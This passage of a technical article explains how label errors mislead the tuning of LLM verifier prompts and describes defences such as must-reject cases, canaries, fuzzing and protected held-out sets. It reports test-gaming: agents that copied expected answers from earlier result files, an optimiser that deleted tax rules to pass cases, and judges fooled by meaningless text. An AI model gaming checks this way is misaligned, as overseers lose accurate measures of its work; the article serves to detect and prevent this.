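Suppose the physics script had handled wrong units properly but had marked 35 correct answers as wrong because they used a different unit, such as "50 cm" where the key has "0.5 m". Prompt A accepts 32 of these, so it appears to accept 46 wrong answers when it really accepts 14. About 70% of the apparent wrong acceptances are therefore label errors. The developer then adds an instruction to reject any answer whose number differs from the key. The resulting prompt D accepts two of the 35, 236 of the other correct answers and 12 wrong answers.

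Benchmark F1 rises from 0.867 to 0.917, while true F1 falls from 0.925 to 0.865. True precision hardly changes, but true recall drops from 90% to 79%. This is the earlier mistake in reverse. A limit on wrong acceptances would not prevent it, because tightening the prompt never pushes them over the limit.

Two large audits of coding benchmarks found mostly this kind of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems and uses software tests to decide whether a model's solution is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

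Of the 82 problems, 49 had tests that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so valid solutions that didn't use that name failed. Another 26 had tests that checked for behaviour the description didn't specify, and the remaining seven had other faults. OpenAI summarises all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed account also includes faulty problem descriptions.

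If a team used these test results as labels for a code-change verifier, the verifier would accept a sound solution and the benchmark would count that as a wrong acceptance. The obvious edit would make the verifier stricter about details that don't matter.

The 82 faulty problems are at least 16% of the full benchmark, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. As models solved more of the sound problems, the faulty ones became a larger share of the failures. Similarly, label errors come to make up most of a verifier's misses as the verifier improves.

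The 2026 audit inspected only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that were too strict but was poorly suited to finding tests that pass wrong solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes describing the parameter that the hidden tests required. A model that agrees with a faulty label may therefore have seen the answer, which is another reason to inspect some agreements.

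OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. The tests come from real projects, where programmers wrote them to check one specific change. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says this tends to make them too strict for judging other solutions.

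Labels for code review have a similar bias for a different reason. Many benchmarks treat human reviewers' comments on a code change as the complete list of its problems. When an automated reviewer finds a real problem that nobody mentioned, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how incomplete such lists can be. It started with 200 code changes whose original reviews contained 391 confirmed issues, and used six language models to suggest more. Two engineers judged each suggestion independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. This added 1,114 valid issues, for a total of 1,505.

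The original reviews thus contained only 26% of the issues now known. If 80% of an automated reviewer's comments are right, and the correct comments are spread evenly over the known issues, its precision would appear to be only about 21% when scored against the original 391. Its developer would mistake most of the correct comments for false alarms and prompt it to make fewer comments.

Even the longer list is probably incomplete. Only 118 of the 1,145 issues the models found came from more than one model, so a seventh model would probably find others. The six models together also found only 31 of the 391 issues from the original reviews. Not every valid issue is worth an engineer's time, since 626 of the 1,505 concern maintainability and readability. A team that wants to flag only bugs would need to relabel the list accordingly.

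A developer therefore has to count the two kinds of label error separately. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, they could lead the developer to loosen the prompt, tighten it, or do both for different kinds of item, and the developer can't tell which from the overall rate of wrong labels.

### The deleted tax rules

In Wahi's contract checker, whose optimiser removed its tax rules, a single fault in data handling produced systematic label errors. The labels came from the records of professional contract reviewers. Each record contained a decision on whether a clause broke policy, the passage in question and a written explanation. The software that turned these records into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the metadata, even if the reviewer's explanation described a violation.

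The optimiser kept an edit if the pass rate on its training cases did not fall. Deleting the tax rules met that condition, which is how the contract without its tax clauses got the label "compliant".

Reporting a violation meant rejecting the contract, so deleting the rules loosened the checker. The benchmark suites in Wahi's account had 9 to 100 cases, and in suites that small, a few inverted labels can misdirect a whole round of tuning.

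Someone with no legal training could have caught the error by comparing each label with the explanation in the same record. That comparison is easy enough to run on every record before tuning starts. An audit should also trace a wrong label to its cause, because if someone had only corrected this one contract by hand, the import fault could still have mislabeled the next batch.

The audit matters more when an automatic optimiser revises the prompt than when a person does. A lawyer who saw a proposal to drop mandatory tax rules would probably have asked why. The optimiser treated the label as correct, and its acceptance rule did not require checking it.

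### When the standard changes during grading

Some wrong labels were correct by the standard the labeler was using at the time. People often discover what they want only after reading a number of outputs. A physics teacher may begin by accepting any sensibly rounded answer, then notice at the eightieth that rounding has hidden a mistake in the method. If the teacher requires two significant figures from then on, the first 80 labels follow a different rule from the rest.

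This is called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out those criteria by grading. The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presented EvalGen, a tool for aligning automatic evaluators with their users' grades.

The change may well be an improvement and shouldn't be forbidden, but it leaves systematic errors in the labels. The teacher labeled coarsely rounded answers "correct" early on and "wrong" later. A verifier that applies the new rule consistently will record misses on the early answers, and a developer who reads only those misses will relax the rule that the teacher has just decided to enforce.

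Drift can also begin with the verifier's developer. A developer who has read thirty well-argued complaints about harsh rejections may start to judge borderline answers more generously. This is one more reason to give the audit to people who have not worked on the prompt.

The remedy is to date each version of the written standard and record which version each label follows. When a rule changes, reviewers regrade the earlier items it affects. They can also mix about twenty old items, unmarked, into each new batch. If the new grades differ from the old ones and no rule has changed, the standard has drifted.

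### Withholding labels that the evidence cannot explain

A team that retunes a verifier every month may not have time for a human audit each time. AutoRefine, the program that Shahidi and colleagues used to tune the code judge at Meta, includes an automatic substitute. Before tuning, a language model called the teacher reads each training example with its label. It gets the same material as the judge, plus whether engineers merged or abandoned the change. If it can explain the label from that material, it writes an explanation, which another model later uses to revise the judge's prompt. Otherwise, AutoRefine leaves the example out of the tuning. The teacher can also reverse a label, but did so for only two of 512 code changes.

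On the real labels, the teacher's choices look sensible. It withheld 60% of the changes that engineers had abandoned after review, 32% of the abandoned drafts and 5.5% of the merged changes. Reviewers' comments offer a partial check. Where they gave a reason for abandoning a change, it was a visible problem in the code for 13 of the 19 changes the teacher kept, but for only 14 of the 38 it withheld. The other reasons included duplicated work and the automatic closing of old proposals, which a judge that reads only the code could never learn to predict.

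To measure the teacher's effect on known errors, Shahidi and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random in a set of 185 changes. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%, mostly by withholding merged changes mislabeled "abandoned". It withheld 13 of those 24 changes, but only three of the 22 abandoned changes mislabeled "merged".

Calculated from the published counts, the share of wrong labels fell from about 25% to 16% among changes marked "abandoned", but only from 25% to 24% among those marked "merged". So the teacher removed many of the errors that would make a judge too strict and left nearly all of those that would make it too lenient. Shahidi and colleagues say that they designed it this way to avoid losing good code changes, and that other users can alter the teacher's instructions.

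The teacher's access to the label may contribute to this imbalance. A model that knows engineers merged a change can nearly always find something to praise in it, but to explain why they abandoned one, it has to point to a defect. Human reviewers who saw the labels could do the same.

In a second test, the judge saw only the proposed code, and hidden tests supplied the labels. Noise fell further, from 25.2% to 14.0%, but the teacher withheld 20 of the 27 genuine failures along with 19 of the 21 false ones. Discarding every "fail" label would have worked equally well. The remaining labels give the judge few examples of bad code to learn from, so they are a poor basis for deciding how lenient it should be.

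A label that the teacher withholds may still be right. On another set from the same benchmark, with its labels unaltered, the teacher withheld none of the 72 passes but 12 of the 13 failures, because the defects in those 12 appeared only when the tests ran. The labels were right, but the judge could not have seen why, however the prompt was worded. If an audit finds many such items among the disagreements, the developer should give the verifier better evidence, such as test results or a reference solution, before changing the prompt.

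## Changing the prompt without accepting more errors

After the label audit, the physics developer still has 30 real misses under prompt A. Editing the prompt can recover some of them, raising recall, by making the verifier either more lenient or better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Making it more lenient also lets more errors through.

### Lowering the bar or telling answers apart

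Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates the two. It assumes that the verifier gathers some amount of evidence for each answer and accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct answers have more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the group averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates, which need only the two acceptance rates:

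d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a more lenient verifier. These are the true values for the three physics prompts:

| Prompt | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.0% | 3.34 | 0.39 |
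| B | 92% | 7.0% | 2.88 | 0.04 |
| C | 95% | 4.1% | 3.38 | 0.04 |

Prompts B and C are equally lenient. C separates correct answers from wrong ones about as well as A does, so it is in effect A with a lower acceptance threshold. B separates them less well. If the developer kept prompt A and lowered its threshold until it accepted 49 wrong answers, the same number as B, it would accept about 290 correct ones, compared with B's 276.

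The faulty labels hide this. With those labels, d′ is 2.94 for A and 3.18 for B, so the harmful edit appears to improve discrimination. The developer has to correct the labels before relying on this comparison.

The formulas also assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. Yes/no verdicts can't test that assumption because they give only one pair of rates, and many trade-off curves pass through a single point. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes getting more points by asking for a confidence level with each verdict and treating every level as a separate threshold. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, however the evidence is distributed in each group.

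If the new prompt's points fall on the old prompt's curve, the edit only moved the threshold. If they fall above it, the verifier has become better at telling correct items from wrong ones. For a quick comparison, a developer can set the thresholds so that both prompts accept the same share of wrong items, say 2%, and see which prompt accepts more correct items.

Many language models can supply a graded score without any change to the prompt. Just before the verdict, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes a score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The printed verdict reduces this score to a yes or no, which loses most of its information about ranking. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge that scored a correct and a failed agent run from 1 to 5 gave them the same score in 88 of 100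 trials. Averaging the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, removed every tie and put the correct run ahead in 69 trials. A 20-point scale raised that to 77. The finer scores still ranked the failed run higher in many trials.

Some models don't give usable gradations of confidence. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models put nearly all the probability on one verdict. In a sample of these verdicts, the other verdict typically had a probability of about one in ten billion, which leaves no room to tune a threshold. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, found that for seven of eight tools the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 points over the default, because the stated confidences took only a few values. With such a model, a developer can write strict, medium and lenient versions of the old prompt and plot their rates to get a rough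 curve to compare the new prompt with.

### Four repairs for one miss

Suppose the audit confirms that prompt A wrongly rejected "50 cm" where the key has "0.5 m". The developer could respond in four ways.

| Repair | What the developer does | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency clause | Adds "Give the student the benefit of the doubt." | Every borderline answer |
| Narrow equivalence rule | Adds "Convert both values to the same unit, then compare them." | Answers whose unit differs from the key's |
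| Missing evidence | Has software convert the value and puts "0.50 m" in the prompt | Answers for which the software finds a conversion |
| Second check | Sends rejected answers to another verifier | Every answer that prompt A rejects |

A general clause, though the easiest kind to write, is the hardest to check because it doesn't specify which wrongly rejected answers the verifier should now accept. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad*, a vendor's report on its own tools, gives an example. An automatic optimiser added a warning to be "cautious of false negatives", apparently to the prompt of a judge that decides whether an answer is relevant to a question. The judge's recall rose from 60.5% to 65.5%, while its precision fell only from 100% to 99.2%.

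The loss of precision may look small because the benchmark made its wrong items by shuffling answers among questions, so most of them were probably easy to reject. Half of the items were correct, so the judge accepted about 0.5% of the wrong ones. If only 5% of the items were correct and the judge's rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 87%. Subtler wrong answers would probably lower it further.

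A narrow rule is safer if it is true outside the benchmark. Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. "100 cm is 1 m" passes this test. "Accept the answer if the number matches" fails, because a developer could only have inferred it from the answers that failed. A numerical limit is sound if it comes from a published standard, but not if it was guessed from three failing cases, even if the wording is identical.

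Wahi is stricter about examples than about rules because a model can overfit to an example just by copying it. An example may not quote a test case or include its names and dates. It must state the principle it illustrates and give one compliant and one non-compliant action. If a developer can't state the principle, the example probably fits only one case.

The position of a rule also matters. In one of Wahi's agents, an instruction to read a reference file caused timeouts in four cases when the agent had no file access. An exception added below that instruction fixed two of them. Placing nearly the same exception above the instruction, and stating that the exception took priority, fixed all four. Prompt A already has a line telling the verifier to reject wrong units, so a conversion rule added at the bottom may have little effect. Rewriting that line would be better.

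Sometimes the problem is a missing fact, such as the rounding rule or a value given in a diagram, rather than the prompt's wording. The developer should then supply the fact, because a more lenient prompt would leave the verifier guessing about what it can't see. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) automates part of this with a judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and passes the item to a person if it is still uncertain. The method calibrates its uncertainty threshold on a held-out set of human-labeled items to keep the share of wrong verdicts below a chosen limit with high probability.

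That limit counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. If the judge gives 1,000 verdicts and at most 5% may be wrong, all 50 errors could be wrong acceptances. At a base rate of 5%, there would also be 50 correct acceptances, so precision would be 50%. A developer who cares about precision needs a separate limit on wrong acceptances.

### A second check for rejected items

The fourth repair leaves the original verifier alone and lets another one overturn its rejections. Cai and colleagues used this design, which they call appeals, while training models on maths problems:

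1. A rule-based checker compares each final answer with the key.
2. Answers that it accepts earn the reward at once.
3. Each rejected answer has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, the small verifier mentioned earlier.
4. If TinyV accepts the answer, it earns the reward after all.

Appealing a random sample of rejections takes less work than appealing all of them, and still gives an estimate of how many correct answers the rules miss. With one appeal for every ten rejections, 16 reversals would suggest about 160 misses. This estimate assumes that every reversal is a real miss and that every answer the rules accept is correct.

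Suppose that 100 of 700 rejected answers are correct, and that the second verifier accepts 90% of those and 10% of the 600 wrong ones. If it saw all 700, it would reverse 150 rejections, 90 rightly and 60 wrongly, so counting reversals would overestimate the number of correct answers rejected by 50%. On one model, TinyV reversed 22.9% of the rejections it saw, but Cai and colleagues do not report how many of those reversals were right.

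The error rates of the two stages combine simply. Let r₁ and f₁ be the shares of correct and wrong items that the first verifier accepts. Let q be the share of its rejections that go to appeal, and let r₂ and f₂ be the shares of correct and wrong appealed items that the second verifier accepts. Then

combined TPR = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × q × r₂

combined FPR = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × q × f₂.

Appeals can only add acceptances, so the combined wrong-acceptance rate can never be lower than the first verifier's. Suppose that every answer prompt A rejects goes to a second verifier, which recovers 60% of the real misses. Recall rises from 90% to 96%, or by 18 answers. The cost depends on f₂:

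| Share of rejected wrong answers that the second check accepts | Wrong acceptances, out of 700 | Precision, 30% of answers correct | Precision, 5% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 14 | 95% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 17 | 94% | 67% |
| 5% | 48 | 86% | 42% |
| 40% | 288 | 50% | 11% |

The rejected answers include 686 wrong ones and only 30 real misses, so a second verifier that accepts just 5% of wrong answers adds 34 wrong acceptances and brings the total almost to prompt B's. The 40% in the last row is extreme but possible. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

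In the homework example, a wrong acceptance was five times as bad as a miss. Recovering 18 misses would justify at most 3.6 extra wrong acceptances, so the second verifier could accept no more than about 0.5% of the wrong answers it sees.

The developer should measure r₂ and f₂ on items that the first verifier rejected, because the rates on all items can be quite different. The same unusual notation may confuse a related model, which will then recover few of the misses. The second verifier should also start without a record of earlier reviews. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that such a record makes verifiers more lenient.

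Sampling 10% of rejections for appeal suits training, where a model writes thousands of answers. It would be unfair in an exam, because two students with the same answer could get different marks. An exam would have to send every rejection to appeal, and would then accept all the wrong answers that appeals let through.

Appeals alone did worse than the rules for most of Cai and colleagues' four models. When the researchers also used the reversals to estimate the miss rate and adjust the training updates, the average result beat the rules for all four. So the appeals may have been more useful for measuring misses than for correcting individual verdicts.

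### Does rewriting the criteria improve discrimination?

Wahi tried to improve a judge that rates the quality of code from 1 to 5. The judge scored the same 54 code directories in six rounds, each with a change to the prompt. The table shows how often its score matched the reference score exactly and how far off it was on average.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
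| 1 | Original criteria | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

None of the first four rounds of edits to the criteria and instructions produced more exact matches than the original prompt, although the fourth had a slightly lower average error. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the scoring criteria and made only one change, which was to ask for the rationale before the score. A language model writes one word after another, so a rationale that follows the score can only justify a number the model has already given. Wahi concludes that constraining the output works better than giving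 the judge more advice.

The evidence for this is weak. The best and worst rounds differed by five directories, and the best round beat the original by three. Wahi ran each version once, and 39 of the 54 reference scores came from another model. Nobody tested the original criteria with the rationale first, so it is unclear how the edits in between affected the final result, if at all.

Exact agreement can also rise when a judge becomes more or less lenient without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. As with the exam marks earlier, moving every score by the same amount can bring a judge closer to the reference, and some of the gain in round six could be a shift of this kind.

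Asking for the rationale before the verdict may have a drawback in training. In Huang and colleagues' tests, meaningless text more easily fooled verifiers that reasoned before giving a verdict. A developer who changes the output order should therefore test the new prompt on nonsense answers as well as ordinary ones.

Quinn and colleagues got a more encouraging result by rewriting the criteria. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a generic prompt for judging customer-service agents. A language model receives the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the criteria in terms of evidence visible in the run, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. RubricForge used 85 labelled runs for the rewriting and 26 others to choose the final version.

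On 62 new runs, 52 of them failures, false passes fell from nine to six, or from 17.3% to 11.5% of the failures. That is a third fewer, although the abstract describes it as roughly half. The whole improvement comes from three runs. In one of them, the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded after the booking system returned an error about the payment amount. The new judge rejected that run, but the main reason it gave was failed authentication.

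The new criteria raised agreement with the true outcomes from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). A judge that rejected every run would have scored 83.9%. Each judge accepted only two of the ten successful runs, and their AUCs were 0.485 and 0.500, no better than guessing. So RubricForge made fewer false passes without accepting fewer successes, but the test does not show that it ranked the runs any better.

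Examples can loosen a verifier unintentionally. Adding four labelled examples to the generic prompt, without changing its criteria, recovered one more successful run but nearly doubled the false passes to 17.

Snowflake reports a much larger test of its groundedness judge, which decides whether a source supports a statement. The judge had been accepting too many unsupported statements, so Snowflake had an optimiser penalise wrong acceptances on a subset of the data where precision was low. The optimiser added one sentence telling the judge to consider indirect evidence and another telling it to reserve high scores for statements with clear support.

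On about 11,000 held-out examples, wrong acceptances fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while misses rose from 561 to 624. The published figures imply that d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.0, more than a stricter threshold alone would explain. These are the company's own results from one judge, but they are the best evidence here that a change in wording can improve discrimination. The edit targeted wrong acceptances and included a loosening sentence to limit misses. A developer who wants to recover misses could do the reverse and pair each new allowance with a specific ground for rejection.

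### Guards on the editing

The cheapest protection is to write some must-reject cases before writing the edit. For the miss "50 cm", these would be wrong answers that resemble it closely:

| Must-reject answer, where the key has "0.5 m" | The mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| "0.5 km" | Ignoring the unit |
| "5 cm" | Converting by the wrong factor |
| "50 m" | Treating 50 as an acceptable number in any unit |
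| "0.5 s" | Accepting a unit that does not measure length |

If the new prompt accepts any of the wrong answers it is tested on, the developer narrows the rule or drops it. Prompt B accepts 80% of answers with the right number and the wrong unit. If its verdicts on different answers were independent, it would have about a 0.03% chance of rejecting five such answers in a row, so testing it on those five would almost certainly have led the developer to narrow or drop the rule.

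The same cases provide little evidence about rare errors. A verifier that rejects all 20 must-reject cases of one kind could still accept up to 14% of such answers, at 95% confidence. With 60 cases, the limit is about 5%. The developer should label these cases by hand, not with the script that labelled the benchmark. In Wahi's contract checker, a must-reject contract without its tax clauses would have revealed that the tax rules had been deleted, even though the benchmark labels were faulty.

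#### Generated wrong answers

A program can write many more test cases than a person. This is called fuzzing, after the practice of testing software with many malformed inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to small rule-based verifiers. The program took a task with a known answer and altered the response in predefined ways, such as leaving the answer incomplete or stating two contradictory results. It then compared a deliberately faulty verifier with a stricter one to find wrong responses that only the faulty one accepted, which showed what needed fixing.

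Ray also added the stricter checks one at a time. The faulty maths verifier accepted any response whose first number matched the answer key, which let through 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictions changed nothing, and tightening the numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining 28. Testing only the first and last versions would not have shown that the contradiction check had no effect on these cases.

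A low acceptance rate can be misleading. One existing validator accepted none of Ray's 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it failed to read any of them. Ray therefore reports a verifier's error rates together with the share of responses it can read. Another verifier accepted none of the wrong responses that a popular maths checker accepted, but it could read only 76 of 100 responses, while the checker could read 90.

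These were toy programs, and the strict versions' perfect scores apply only to the generated cases. The same method works for prompts, with the old prompt as the strict verifier and the new one as the loose verifier. If every generated answer is wrong, every newly accepted one is an error, and nobody has to label anything. A language model's verdict can vary between runs, so each case should be run several times. The developer should keep some kinds of alteration out of the tuning, or the new prompt may reject only the kinds used in it.

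#### Impossible cases

Wahi also recommends planting a case that no honest system can pass, known as a canary. The idea came from a contract benchmark in which one faulty case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Some agents still scored 47 out of 47 because they had found earlier results in their working folder and copied the expected answers. Without those files, one of these agents scored 68.1%.

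For the physics verifier, a canary could be "0.5 kg" as the answer to a question about length, deliberately labelled "correct". A good verifier rejects it and so cannot get a perfect score. If a new prompt accepts it, either the prompt has become far too loose or the answer labels have leaked into it. The developer should leave the canary out of the score used to choose prompts, because accepting it would otherwise count as an improvement. A canary does not detect a prompt that is wrong only about units, so must-reject cases are still necessary.

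#### Small edits and readable output

Wahi's system normally allows at most two changed instructions and one new example per round. Small edits make it easier to see which change caused a new error, and they slow the build-up of rules that each fit one test case. The limit in the optimiser's instructions has to match the one the system enforces. Wahi's optimiser was told it could make four changes and add three examples, so the system sometimes rejected edits that followed the instructions.

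The system also checks that the program can still read the edited prompt and that the required output format is unchanged. These checks guard against prompts like the gutted one described at the start, which won because the software filled in a 3 for every missing score. Wahi credits a human audit with catching that prompt, though the paper also lists it among those that automatic checks rejected.

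The measurement therefore depends on how the software treats an unreadable verdict. Quinn and colleagues count it as a rejection, which prevents a broken reply from passing a failed run but also creates misses. If 3% of the physics verifier's replies were unreadable, about nine of the 300 correct answers would be listed as misses for that reason alone. A developer might then loosen the criteria to fix a formatting fault. *Memory Is a Derivation* handles this better by excluding unreadable verdicts from the results and reporting them separately as scoring errors. The developer should also reject any prompt that produces more unreadable verdicts than the old one, since otherwise a prompt could score better by producing them on the hard cases.

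Checks of this sort take very little compute compared with running the benchmark. In Wahi's largest run, the models that diagnosed failures, wrote edits and reviewed them used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the evaluation used about 45 million. It makes sense to run the format checks and must-reject cases first, but they cannot replace the full evaluation. Over about fifty rounds, six edits passed the automatic checks and a language model's review and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

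## Testing the new version before and after release

A prompt that rejects all the must-reject cases can still do worse than the old prompt on ordinary items. The easiest way to check is to read the items that the old prompt rejected and the new one accepts.

### Reading the newly accepted set

1. Run both prompts on the same items, with the same model and settings.
2. List every item whose verdict changed, with new acceptances and new rejections on separate lists.
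3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the labels to judge the items.
4. Compare the share of new acceptances that are correct with the break-even share that follows from the prices of the two errors.

If prompt B accepts everything that prompt A did, it also accepts 41 more physics answers, of which six are correct (15%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 28%). That is far below the break-even share, which is 83% when a wrong acceptance is five times as bad as a miss, as in the homework example, and 50% when both errors are equally bad.

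The reviewer can check a random sample of ten answers instead of all 41, which takes 40 minutes at four minutes an answer. The sample would include one or two correct answers on average, and the chance of finding five or more is about 0.2%.

This check needs no benchmark labels, so it also works on recent items from actual use. If only 5% of those items are correct, 1,000 of them would produce about 49 new acceptances, of which one would be correct. A developer who reads only benchmark items would see six correct answers in 41 new acceptances and overrate the prompt.

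Some verdicts change by chance, because a language model can answer differently when given the same prompt twice. Running the old prompt twice shows how many changes to expect by chance alone. Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged test suite usually moved the pass rate by at most one case. The pass rate can stay steady even when verdicts flip in opposite directions, so the comparison should be item by item.

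The list of new rejections also matters, even when the edit was meant only to recover misses, because any correct item on it is a miss the edit created. Neither list includes errors that both prompts make, such as the 14 wrong answers that A already accepted.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether two classifiers differ in accuracy on the same items. It ignores items that both get right or both get wrong, since those don't favour either one. If the two are equally accurate, each remaining item is equally likely to favour either classifier. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

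| Labels used | Answers that favour A | Answers that favour B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty benchmark labels | 8 | 33 | 0.0001 |
| The truth | 35 | 6 | 0.000005 |

Both results are highly significant, but they point in opposite directions. The p-value accounts only for chance in which answers ended up in the benchmark. It assumes every label is correct, so it can't detect a script that ignores units. A larger benchmark labelled by the same script would make the misleading result look more certain. With 2,000 answers, the split would be about 66 to 16 in B's favour, and the p-value would drop below one in ten million.

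Comparing the prompts on the same items makes the test much more sensitive. If A and B had scored 92.3% and 94.8% on two separate sets of 1,000 answers, the p-value would be about 0.02. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends the same pairing when one judge compares two models. Even a paired test has little power on a small benchmark, because at least six verdicts must change before the p-value can fall below 0.05, even if they all change in the same direction.

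The test also counts both kinds of error equally. For the homework grader, prompt B is better only if more than 83% of its new acceptances are correct. According to the faulty labels, 33 of 41 are, or 80%, and the weighted error total is 129 for A and 136 for B. A developer who had set the weights beforehand would therefore have kept prompt A despite the bad labels, but by a small margin.

### What picking the best score adds

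Developers usually test more than one new prompt. Suppose someone writes 20 prompts that each give the right verdict on 85% of items in the long run. On a benchmark of 100 items, each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is typically 1.87 standard errors above the average, so the top prompt will score about 91% or 92%. This gain of six to seven points is due entirely to chance and disappears on new items.

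| Equally good prompts tried | Expected false gain, 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 points | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.0 points | 4.5 | 2.2 |

These figures assume that the prompts make independent errors. Successive edits of one prompt make many of the same errors, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the false gain from 20 prompts on 100 items drops to about three points.

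Building each edit on the last can inflate the benchmark score more than choosing among finished prompts. Suppose ten useless edits are tested on a benchmark of 100 items. Each edit flips the verdicts on four different borderline items, and each flip is as likely to break a verdict as to fix it. Picking the single best edit gives an expected false gain of 2.9 points. Keeping every edit that raised the score gives an expected false gain of 7.5 points, because the lucky results add up. Most prompts are loosened this way, with the higher-scoring version becoming the starting point for the next edit.

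Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their score each time. With an ordinary leaderboard, the error in the scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If the predictions are all fixed in advance, the error grows far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

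### Held-out items and restricted scores

The usual protection is a held-out set that isn't used to write or choose prompts. Wahi's system splits each test suite once, before tuning starts, with the same proportion of passes and failures in both parts. The models that write and review edits never see the held-out cases. The program reads only the overall pass rate on those cases, and it warns if the pass rate rises on the tuning cases but not on the held-out ones.

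On Wahi's largest suite, pass rates rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this unlikely to be coincidence and calls it the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalisation. But a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases, which could easily be luck. Most of the other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, and Wahi uses those results as a warning of possible problems.

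A held-out set wears out if the developer keeps checking it and reacting to the result. Competition organisers limit how often people can submit and how precisely they see their scores. Blum and Hardt's Ladder goes further:

1. It scores each new submission on the held-out data.
2. If the score beats the best one so far by more than a fixed margin, it announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
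3. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the contestant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.02 the announced score can rise at most about 50 times. This limits how much anyone can learn about the held-out labels, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's rankings were very close to the ordinary rankings.

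The guarantee is weak at the sizes common in prompt work. For 20 prompts and 1,000 items, the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the announced score is within about 30 points of the true score. That is a worst case, and hiding small score changes is still useful because developers can't chase changes they never see. The practice has to cover the whole team, because five developers who each keep their own best score amount to one contestant with five accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds.

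Thresholdout, the main reusable holdout algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares a prompt's scores on the tuning and held-out sets. If the scores are close, it reports the tuning score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added and counts the query toward a limit. Once the limit is reached, the algorithm stops answering. With a threshold of four points, it reports 94% for a prompt that scores 94% in tuning and 92% on held-out items, and a number near 86% for one that scores 94% and 86%. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted ideas Thresholdout can handle grows with the square of the held-out set's size.

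These methods keep the reported score close to what the prompt would score on unlimited new items labelled the same way, so they don't help if the faulty script also labelled the held-out physics answers. With a margin of two points, the Ladder would show A's share of correct verdicts as 92% and B's as 94%.

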